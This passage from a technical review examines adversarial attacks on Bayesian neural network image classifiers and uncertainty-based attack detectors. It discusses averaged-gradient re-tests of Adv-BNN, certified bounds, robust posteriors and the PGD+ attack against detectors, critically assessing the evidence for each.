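To explain why random weights help only after adversarial training, Liu and colleagues start from the linear approximation, in which the loss on an attacked image is the clean loss plus a penalty proportional to the size of the gradient. Adversarial training therefore keeps gradients small on the training images, but on complex datasets they remain large on the test images. Random weights might smooth the network in a way that carries over better to the test images. This is plausible, especially for a dataset with 126 training images per class. But if so, other ways of reducing overfitting might produce the same gain, and the study doesn't include one as a control.

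### The re-test with averaged gradients

Liu and colleagues expected the noise in their one-draw attack to cancel over many steps. To check, they increased the number of steps to 1,000, and accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy can level off either because the attack has converged or because it is stuck. With a fixed step size and a new noisy gradient sign at each step, the image keeps jittering, and more steps do not reduce the jitter.

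In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Roland Zimmermann averaged the gradient over several draws at each step instead. He ran the attack for 150 steps on the released STL-10 model and used 40 draws for predictions. He also retuned the adversarial training of the ordinary network and trained a new Adv-BNN using the averaged attack. The first row below comes from Liu and colleagues' tests. The ordinary networks have no random weights, so each has only one figure per budget.

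| Network (STL-10) | Clean (%) | 0.035, one draw (%) | 0.035, averaged (%) | 0.07, one draw (%) | 0.07, averaged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original settings | 63.2 | 27.4 | – | 7.0 | – |
| Ordinary, retuned | 53.9 | 30.6 | – | 10.8 | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 8.6 |
| Adv-BNN, trained on averaged attacks | 53.2 | 38.2 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 13.4 |

Averaging removed 7.3 percentage points of Adv-BNN's apparent robustness at the smaller budget and 12.5 at the larger one. This is the firmest result in the table, because only the attack changed. (The 31.2% for the new Adv-BNN under the one-draw attack at 0.07 is identical to its averaged figure at 0.035, so it may be a copying error.)

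The comparison with ordinary networks is less clear. Under the averaged attack, Adv-BNN is still more robust than the ordinary network with the original settings, by 2.9 points at 0.035 and 1.6 at 0.07. Its advantage disappears only against the retuned network, where the extra robustness came with a 9.3-point drop in clean accuracy. Adv-BNN's clean accuracy of 59.9% is between those of the two ordinary networks. Linear interpolation between them gives a robust accuracy of about 28.5% at 0.035 and 8.4% at 0.07 for that clean accuracy. Adv-BNN's 30.3% and 8.6% are slightly higher, so there might be a small real benefit at the lower budget, although interpolating from only two points is crude.

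The Adv-BNN trained on averaged attacks is easier to compare with the retuned network, because their clean accuracies are within a point of each other. The Adv-BNN leads by 0.6 points at a perturbation size of 0.035 and by 2.6 points at 0.07. With 8,000 test images, the smaller gap could easily be chance. The larger gap is too big to come from the choice of test images, but it could come from variation between training runs, since the table gives one result per method and no measure of spread. Zimmermann grants that the lead could be due only to the choice of settings. Feng and colleagues add that any remaining robustness may come entirely from the adversarial training.

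Zimmermann re-tested only STL-10, leaving out CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-143 because of problems in the published code, so the gains on those two datasets may not shrink by the same amount. Their original figures are still unreliable, because the one-draw attack has the same flaw on all three datasets. Zimmermann's attack also followed the gradient of the expected loss, so an attack on the mean prediction might lower Adv-BNN's accuracy further.

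Averaged attacks make training much slower. With 10 PGD steps, a training update takes 11 gradient computations if each step uses one draw and 101 if each step uses 10, including the one for the weights.

### Keeping the draws different

Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk* that the usual way of training a Bayesian network on attacked images can collapse onto a single mode of the posterior, which makes the network less robust than it could be. A posterior usually has many modes, which are separate regions of weight space where the weights fit the data well.

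In a mean-field network like Adv-BNN, the approximate posterior q usually covers only one mode of the true posterior. This is because q is a Gaussian, which has a single peak, and the KL divergence that variational inference minimises heavily penalises q for putting probability where the posterior has almost none. The draws are then variations on one network and probably share its weaknesses. Draws from several modes would be harder to attack, because one perturbation would have to fool networks that may have little in common.

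In *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*, Doan and colleagues try to keep the posterior approximation spread over several modes and add an information-gain term to the training objective. They reason that a robust network should ignore the perturbation and use only the informative content of an image, so it should learn the same amount from a clean image and its attacked version. The term measures the difference between these two amounts, and training reduces it. They prove that this brings the risk on attacked images closer to the risk on clean ones, so the guarantee is of little use when the clean risk is high.

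They claim up to 20% better robustness than adversarial training and Adv-BNN on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 at a budget of 0.035. The abstract describes the attack only as PGD and doesn't mention averaging over draws. Averaging made a 7.3-point difference on STL-10 at the same budget, and it could make a larger one for this method, since draws from different modes should have more varied gradients. The claim is hard to believe without a test that averages over enough draws.

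### Training against guaranteed bounds

Any attack used in training may miss the worst perturbation. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, avoid attacks and train against a calculated bound on the damage. They begin by changing the likelihood. For a given set of weights, they mix the probability of the true class on the clean image with its lowest probability anywhere within the budget:

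$$p_{\text{rob}}(y \mid x, w) = \lambda\, p(y \mid x, w) + (1-\lambda) \min_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} p(y \mid x', w)$$

In most of the experiments λ is 0.25, so the worst-case term has a coefficient of 0.75. The minimum is inside the average over network weights, so each draw of the weights has its own worst-case perturbation. This is stricter than Adv-BNN, which uses a single perturbation for all draws.

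Finding the exact minimum is impractical, but interval bound propagation gives a guaranteed lower bound. It replaces each pixel value with the range the attacker could give it and passes these ranges through the network. Suppose a unit has weights of 2 and −1, its first input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and its second lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The midpoints give an output of 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. Each input can move by 0.1, which can change the output by at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. At the last layer, the bound combines the lowest possible score for the true class with the highest possible scores for the others.

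Interval bound propagation often gives ranges that are too wide, because it ignores dependencies between units. If two units always share the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is zero, but the method gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. A network can therefore be robust even if this method cannot certify it. Training against the bounds favours weights that keep the ranges narrow.

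Wicker and colleagues use the same calculation to certify the mean prediction, computing the bounds separately for each draw and averaging them. Suppose a two-class network has two draws, and the true class's probability is at least 0.7 in one and at least 0.4 in the other. The true class's mean probability is then at least 0.55 and the other class's is at most 0.45, so no perturbation within the budget can change the predicted class, even though the second draw alone has no guarantee. The certificate is exact for a fixed set of draws, but holds only with some statistical confidence if the defender samples new weights for each prediction.

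| Dataset | Budget | Certified accuracy, best network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | up to 75% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.1 | up to 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | up to 50% |

The best MNIST and CIFAR-10 results came from SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited during ordinary training. These networks were small, with one hidden layer for MNIST and FashionMNIST. The perturbation budget was a third of the usual size for MNIST and an eighth for CIFAR-10, but FashionMNIST had its usual budget of 0.1. At that budget, networks trained on clean images kept less than 10% accuracy under PGD, so the FashionMNIST result is strong.

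Without this training, the certified accuracy on MNIST was zero for networks trained on clean images and for those trained on PGD images. The PGD-trained networks still kept around 80% accuracy under PGD attack. They may have been that robust, or the attack may have been too weak.

The attack is suspect. The study's main text doesn't explain how PGD handled the random weights. According to Feng and colleagues, the code averaged the draws' gradients and applied softmax twice, which raised an HMC network's apparent robust accuracy on FashionMNIST from about 6% to 40%. So the attack averaged over draws, but it targeted the expected loss instead of the mean prediction. Wicker and colleagues found that more faithful inference resists PGD better, but they used the same attack. That finding is therefore doubtful too, although their certificates don't depend on the attack code.

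In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues later extended certification from a fixed set of draws to the posterior itself. They pass ranges of weights through the network along with ranges of pixel values, which lets them bound both the share of the posterior that is robust and the exact mean prediction. The method works on already trained networks, including those trained with the robust likelihood.

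### Is the result still a posterior?

Feng and colleagues object that none of these methods is proper Bayesian inference. Variational inference is justified because raising the ELBO brings q closer to the posterior. This no longer holds when attacked images replace the data, when Doan and colleagues add terms to the objective, or when Wicker and colleagues alter the likelihood.

A short calculation makes the objection precise for Adv-BNN. Let A(q) be the amount by which the attack lowers the data term of the ELBO. It can't be negative, because the attacker could always leave the image alone. Since log p(D) equals the ELBO plus the divergence from q to the posterior,

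$$\log p(D) - \mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)\big) + A(q)$$

The left-hand side can't be negative, so the new objective is still a lower bound on log p(D), as Liu and colleagues point out. But raising it now reduces the sum of the error in the approximate posterior and the damage done by the attack, so training can worsen the approximation if that reduces the damage by more. The spread of the weights then no longer reflects only the uncertainty left by the data.

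This matters to anyone who uses a Bayesian network for its uncertainty, though perhaps not to someone who only wants a robust classifier. Feng and colleagues want a defence to preserve the network's usefulness for estimating uncertainty.

One reply is that Bayes' rule can be generalised. *Generalized* Bayesian inference replaces the negative log-likelihood with some other loss and looks for the distribution q that best balances a low average loss against closeness to the prior. For a loss ℓ(w) that depends only on the weights and the data, the answer is

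$$q(w) \propto p(w)\, e^{-\ell(w)}$$

*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) uses this approach to define "adversarially robust posteriors" and derives guarantees about their performance on new data, though so far only for linear regression. The robust likelihood of Wicker and colleagues fits the formula because each setting of the weights has its own worst case. Adv-BNN doesn't fit directly, because its attacker chooses a perturbation against the whole distribution q, which makes the loss of one set of weights depend on how probable all the others are.

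Wicker and colleagues make the stronger claim that their robust likelihood is a well-defined probability, but its values for the different labels don't add up to 1, although each lies between 0 and 1. If a two-class network's probability for "cat" can range from 0.6 to 0.8 within the budget, its probability for "dog" ranges from 0.2 to 0.4. The worst cases are 0.6 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", which add up to 0.8. One could assign the missing 0.2 to an extra outcome that never occurs in the data. Bayes' rule would then apply, but to an odd model in which fragile weights are unlikely because they predict that extra outcome.

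### Putting the attacker into the model

The 2025 paper *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* offers a more direct reply. Its three researchers, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, treat the attacked image x′ as an unobserved variable and the attacker as a random process, p(x′ | x, w). They assume that the label depends on the attacked image, so the likelihood is an average over possible attacks:

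$$p(y \mid x, w) = \int p(y \mid x', w)\, p(x' \mid x, w)\, dx'$$

These probabilities do add up to 1. Multiplying them together over the training set, and then by the prior, gives what the paper calls the robust posterior. It differs from the posterior of the original model, as Feng and colleagues say it must, but it is the exact posterior of an explicitly stated model. If the attacker always produces one fixed attack and each weight has a single value, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training.

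Arce and colleagues also prove that no joint distribution produces the conditional distributions in *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (Ye and Zhu, 2018), so that method's sampler has no valid posterior to sample from. They add that this criticism is formal and does not address how well the method works.

Their own model also has weaknesses. It assumes that the training labels came from attacked images, but people assigned them by looking at the clean versions. The inference may therefore be coherent, but it rests on a false account of how the labels were produced. PGD also normally uses the true label, which makes x′ depend on y, so the probabilities need not add up to 1. Attacking the network's predicted class instead would avoid this problem.

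In practice, variational inference approximates the robust posterior. The ELBO now contains the logarithm of an average over attacks, which is hard to optimise, so Jensen's inequality is used to move the logarithm inside the average. Training then minimises the average loss on randomly attacked images plus the usual KL term. This is close to Adv-BNN, except that each draw has its own attack and the attack is noisy. Using Jensen's inequality also adds a gap between the objective and the ELBO, so training again pulls q towards something other than the posterior it is meant to approximate.

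Several versions were tested on MNIST with an l2 budget of 2. Two of the defences leave training unchanged and try to undo the attack at test time. For each attacked image, they average the network's predictions on the training images, weighting each prediction by how likely the attacker would have been to produce the attacked image from that training image. The "online" version also gives more weight to draws that explain the attacked image well.

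| Defence | Clean (%) | One-step PGD (%) | 50-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 32 | 6 |
| Conventional adversarial training | 87 | 44 | 14 |
| Noisy one-step attacks on every image | 84 | 72 | 58 |
| Noisy one-step attacks on half the images | 96 | 81 | 67 |
| Mixture of attack types | 97 | 86 | 70 |
| Attacks from a learned network, half the images | 96 | 81 | 60 |
| Undoing the attack, offline | 87 | 80 | 77 |
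| Undoing the attack, online | 89 | 83 | 81 |

Adding noise to the training attacks had a large effect. When both methods used one-step attacks on half the training images, accuracy under 50-step PGD was 14% with conventional adversarial training and 67% with the noisy version. However, the noise may have helped only by preventing the overfitting that Mądry and colleagues saw in networks trained on one-step attacks. A better baseline would have trained on multi-step PGD, the standard method.

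The table also can't show whether Bayesian weights help, because every network in it is Bayesian. The attack budget is also modest and would change each pixel value by about 0.07 if spread evenly over an MNIST image. The main text doesn't specify whether the attacks averaged over draws, or whether PGD took the gradient through the step that undoes the attack. If PGD attacked only the underlying network, the 77% and 81% come from a transfer attack.

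The noisy defences again did much better than conventional adversarial training on two regression tasks, predicting wine quality and buildings' energy needs. On the wine data, PGD raised the typical prediction error from 0.75 to 15.19 for the undefended network, 6.46 for the one given conventional adversarial training and 0.90 for the one trained against a learned attacker.

### Against the best ordinary networks

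Feng and colleagues cite the public benchmark RobustBench as the standard for measuring robustness at the usual perturbation budgets, and note that its results rely on adversarial training. None of the Adv-BNN, Wicker or 2025 framework experiments described above used AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so their figures can't be compared with modern benchmark scores.

Adv-BNN's advantage appears much smaller against an older ordinary network. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network kept 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Liu and colleagues didn't report results at 8/255, but interpolating linearly between their results at 0.015 and 0.035 gives about 36% for their ordinary network and 50% for Adv-BNN. A different architecture and training recipe therefore added about ten points without Bayesian weights, equal to most of the 14 points that Adv-BNN seemed to add. Adv-BNN's remaining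 lead of about four points over the 2017 network was measured under a one-draw attack. If averaging over several draws lowered its accuracy as much on CIFAR-10 as on STL-10, it would fall behind the 2017 network.

Wicker and colleagues describe their 50% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 as comparable to the best results for ordinary networks, so they don't claim a gain from Bayesian weights. Their main experiments don't include an ordinary network trained against the same bounds, a comparison that would have isolated the effect of those weights.

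The evidence for a benefit therefore comes mostly from Zimmermann's network trained on averaged attacks, which led by 0.6 and 2.6 points on one dataset. Adv-BNN needs extra memory and computation, which might be just as useful in an ordinary network with twice the weights or in a small group of adversarially trained networks with averaged predictions.

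## Whether the network's uncertainty reveals the attack

A Bayesian neural network that misclassifies an attacked image could still be useful if its uncertainty rose enough for a detector to reject the image. The networks in the benchmark by Feng and colleagues had almost no robust accuracy, but they could in principle have supported a good detector.

### Answering correctly and declining to answer

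A system that can decline to answer gives the predicted class if the network's uncertainty is at most a threshold τ and rejects the image otherwise. The attacker therefore has to change the predicted class and also keep the uncertainty at or below τ.

Feng and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Florian Tramèr that detection is nearly as hard as robust classification, although it seems much easier. Suppose a detector accepts every clean image, and every altered image within a distance ε of a clean one is either rejected or classified correctly. If an attacker moves an image by at most ε/2, the defender can search everything within ε/2 of the result for an image that the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because the original image is in range and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is within ε of the original, so the network classifies it correctly. A perfect detector at ε therefore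 gives a perfect classifier at ε/2. The search would take far too long in practice, but a claim of strong detection still deserves as much suspicion as a claim of high robust accuracy.

### Total, data and model uncertainty

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For class probabilities p_c,

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

This is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely (0.693 for two classes). The total uncertainty of a Bayesian network is the entropy of its mean prediction p̄, and it has two parts:

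$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i)}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{model}}$$

Here p_i is the full list of class probabilities from draw i. Data uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual draws. Model uncertainty, I, also called epistemic uncertainty or mutual information, is the rest of the total uncertainty and measures how much the draws disagree.

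| Probability of "cat" in two draws | Total | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

In the top row, both draws are similarly uncertain about the picture. In the middle row, each draw is confident, but their predictions contradict each other. People who hope to detect attacks expect attacked images to produce predictions like those in the middle row. If the picture shows a cat, the attacker wants the result in the bottom row, where both draws are confidently wrong.

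Data uncertainty can't be negative, so model uncertainty is never larger than total uncertainty. An attacker who pushes total uncertainty close to zero therefore pushes model uncertainty close to zero too, and doesn't need to know which of these two measures the detector uses.

### The dropout detector and its defeat

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, ran each image through a dropout network 50 times and used the variance of the predictions to detect attacks. They combined this variance with an estimate of how close the image's internal representation was to those of training images. The combined detector had an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random unattacked one, so guessing scores 50%.

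Although none of the attacks tried to evade the detector, one of them often failed to raise the network's uncertainty. When an iterated version of FGSM stopped as soon as the predicted class changed, 83.4% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images had higher uncertainty than their clean versions, but only 4.0% did when the attack continued well past the class boundary. A different draw can easily flip an image just over the boundary back to its original class, but a few more steps make the draws agree on the wrong class. The combined detector still caught the longer attack, with an AUC of 95.4%, but the density estimate must have been responsible for most of that performance.

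Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested the dropout detector separately. It caught 75% of attacked images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attack was not designed to evade it. They first tried to evade it by treating "adversarial" as an extra class to avoid, but the detector still caught 60% of attacked images. They traced this result to a badly scaled loss that gradient descent couldn't optimize well.

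They then sampled several dropout networks, averaged their losses and altered the image to make all of them predict the same wrong class. This is a targeted EOT attack, and it worked on 98% of images. The attack did not need to compute the uncertainty, because the networks' predictions vary little when they all choose the same class.

Random weights did not prevent the attack, but they forced it to use larger perturbations. The average l2 length rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where people could begin to notice the change. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold to 1.1, which was still invisible. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors and considered only this one "not completely broken".

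In 2017, Rawat and colleagues also proposed using uncertainty to detect attacks, because it rose with the attack budget in their tests. They correctly used the gradient of the mean prediction over 100 draws, but their attack was FGSM, which is not designed to keep uncertainty low. Random noise raised uncertainty similarly, so a detector based on uncertainty would also reject many harmless noisy images. One of their four networks was highly confident about some kinds of pure noise, which suggests that its uncertainty did not reliably indicate how unusual an image was.

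### Cats, dogs and faulty noise

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, argued that detectors should use model uncertainty instead of total uncertainty. A digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 has high total uncertainty but isn't an attack. Smith and Gal blended pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. One produced plausible but ambiguous digits, and the other overlaid the pixels, which gives images unlike any real digit. Total uncertainty rose for both, but model uncertainty peaked only for the overlaid images.

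They then tested detection on photographs of cats and dogs, using a ResNet with dropout near its output and 20 draws. The detector had to separate attacked images from a mixture of clean and noisy ones. The table gives AUC scores at an l-infinity budget of 10/255.

| Attack | Total uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Iterated FGSM | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 0.05 | 0.66 |

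Model uncertainty seemed somewhat useful for detecting the iterated attacks. The near-zero scores for total uncertainty mean the network was more confident about attacked images than about nearly all others.

Feng and colleagues found two faults in the public code that could have produced this pattern, besides a doubled softmax that weakened the attacks:

- **Batch statistics.** Batch-normalisation layers rescale a network's internal values. The code left them in training mode, where they use the statistics of the current batch. Clean, noisy and attacked images went through in separate batches, so the detector may have been picking up differences between batches.
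- **Noisy images.** Pixel values ran from 0 to 255, but the code clipped the noisy images to the range from 0 to 1. This erased most of their content and made them look nearly alike, so their model uncertainty was very low.

The clipping alone could explain the encouraging scores. Suppose half of the unattacked images were noisy, and all of these had lower model uncertainty than every attacked image. An AUC of 0.71 would then be the average of 1.0 on the noisy images and 0.42 on the clean ones, and 0.42 is worse than guessing.

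After correcting the code, Feng and colleagues found no sign that detection worked. When they rejected the most uncertain images, accuracy on the rest stayed flat or fell, and model uncertainty was no better than total uncertainty. They did not recompute the AUC after fixing each fault, so each one's contribution is unclear. Their strongest attack started with dropout off and ended with 40 steps that lowered the uncertainty.

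Other results suggest that the best measure depends on the attack, which a defender may not know when choosing a measure. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024), model uncertainty did worse than total uncertainty at detecting FGSM images but was the best measure for detecting PGD images.

Smith and Gal blamed dropout's crude approximation of the posterior for its failure to provide a convincing defence on its own, and they expected better inference to help. Tests on HMC and FSVI can check whether it does.

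### PGD+ step by step

Feng and colleagues designed PGD+ to defeat the classifier and the detector together. It works as follows:

1. Record the class that the Bayesian network predicts for the clean image.
2. Run 40 steps of PGD to raise the loss of that class, following the mean-prediction gradient over 10 new draws at each step.
3. Starting from the resulting image, run 40 more steps that lower the total uncertainty, again with 10 draws each. Under the l-infinity norm, each step is

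$$x' \leftarrow x' - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} H(\bar p(x'))\big)$$

4. After every step in both stages, project the image back onto the ball of radius ε around the original, so that the second stage gets no extra budget.

The order of the stages matters because lowering entropy usually strengthens whichever answer already has the highest probability. Suppose that after the first stage, the network gives a picture of a cat mean probabilities of 0.4 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog", an entropy of 0.67. The second stage might move these to 0.1 and 0.9, an entropy of 0.33, making the network more confident in the wrong answer. If the attack started by lowering the entropy of the prediction for the clean image, it would make the network more confident in the correct answer.

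PGD+ doesn't need the true class. This is a small disadvantage for the attacker when the network already misclassifies the clean image, because the first stage then pushes the image away from the wrong class and sometimes into the right one.

The attack takes 80 × 10 = 800 gradient computations per image. In preliminary tests, it was stronger than an 80-step attack on accuracy alone or on a weighted sum of accuracy and uncertainty. Carlini and Wagner had used a similar two-stage attack on the density part of the 2017 detector, first fooling the classifier and then adjusting the image until it passed.

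### Average selective accuracy

To score a detector, Feng and colleagues mix equal numbers of clean and attacked images and rank them by total uncertainty. They reject the most uncertain 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 99%, measure accuracy on the remaining images each time, and average the 100 results. They give three reference values, which assume that the network gets every clean image right and every attacked image wrong:

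- **87.5% for perfect detection.** All the attacked images go first, so accuracy rises from 50% to 100% by the time half the images are gone, and stays there.
- **50% for random rejection.** Accuracy stays at 50% throughout.
- **12.5% for complete failure.** All the clean images go first, so accuracy falls from 50% to zero and stays there.

The 87.5% and 12.5% figures are calculated as if accuracy changed in a straight line as images are rejected, which is only approximately true. With 50 clean and 50 attacked images, a perfect detector that has rejected 25 leaves 50 correct answers out of 75, or 66.7%, while a straight line would give 75%. Applying the definition exactly gives about 84.4% for perfect detection and 15.6% for complete failure.

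Average selective accuracy is also a generous measure because it gives equal weight to every rejection rate, although few users would accept a system that rejects half of its clean images. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the share of attacks caught when the detector wrongly rejects only 1% of clean images, which an average over all thresholds doesn't show.

### The detection results

The table shows average selective accuracy at the usual budgets, with the small convolutional network for MNIST and FashionMNIST and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10.

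| Dataset | Inference method | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | PGD+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| MNIST | MC dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| MNIST | Mean-field | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| MNIST | FSVI | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 |
| FashionMNIST | MC dropout | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 |
| FashionMNIST | Mean-field | 62.0 | 30.7 | 24.9 |
| FashionMNIST | FSVI | 69.6 | 30.9 | 24.2 |
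| CIFAR-10 | MC dropout | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mean-field | 82.4 | 19.8 | 19.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | FSVI | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

On CIFAR-10, all three methods scored about 20% under PGD+, close to complete failure. The detectors mostly rejected clean images and kept attacked ones. Ordinary PGD did almost as much damage without targeting uncertainty, for the same reason that the longer attack lowered uncertainty in 2017. On MNIST, the second stage greatly weakened the detectors for mean-field inference and FSVI but slightly helped the one for MC dropout.

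The FGSM scores look good partly because FGSM leaves many images correctly classified, which also explains why some scores exceed the value for perfect detection.

Feng and colleagues suggest that FSVI is more robust than MC dropout and mean-field inference on ResNet-18. Under PGD+ on CIFAR-10, however, FSVI leads by at most 0.4 percentage points, which is less than the reported uncertainty in the mean-field score.

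HMC is the exception, scoring 60.2% on MNIST, ten points above random rejection, although the summary of the results describes all methods as failing and coming close to the minimum. On FashionMNIST, HMC scored 41.3%, worse than random but well above the other methods.

The HMC network seems to have been less confident in general. Its average loss on clean MNIST images was 0.20, compared with 0.02 or less for the other three methods. Training on only 10,000 images may have contributed to this. If its draws were near-copies of one network, as its short sampling run suggests, the extra uncertainty would come from uncertainty in each draw's predictions and not from disagreement between draws. Reporting data and model uncertainty separately would show whether this is the case, but the published scores use only total uncertainty.

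The number of attack draws also matters more here than for classification, where the attack succeeded anyway. Ten draws per step may have been too few to find the images on which the HMC network is confidently wrong. The attacker could have used all 100 stored draws, so 60.2% is best read as an upper limit on this detector's performance under attack.

### Hiding unfamiliar images

Bayesian networks are also supposed to flag images from outside their training classes, such as a photograph of a house number given to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images and used PGD to lower the network's total uncertainty about the unfamiliar ones. This is easier than fooling a classifier and a detector together, because every answer to an unfamiliar image is wrong, so the attacker only has to make the network confident in one of them.

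On CIFAR-10, average selective accuracy fell from between 77.5% and 80.5% to about 15.3% for all three methods, which is the score for complete failure under the exact calculation. On MNIST, FSVI had the best score before the attack, at 84.1%, and the worst afterwards, at 15.5%. HMC again did better than the rest, with 47.2% on MNIST and 45.1% on FashionMNIST, but both scores are below that of random rejection.

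FGSM barely affected the CIFAR-10 scores, which stayed between 73.0% and 78.2%. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* treats the whole predictive distribution as something an attacker can target. These results support that view, since the attack made the detector reject familiar images without altering them.
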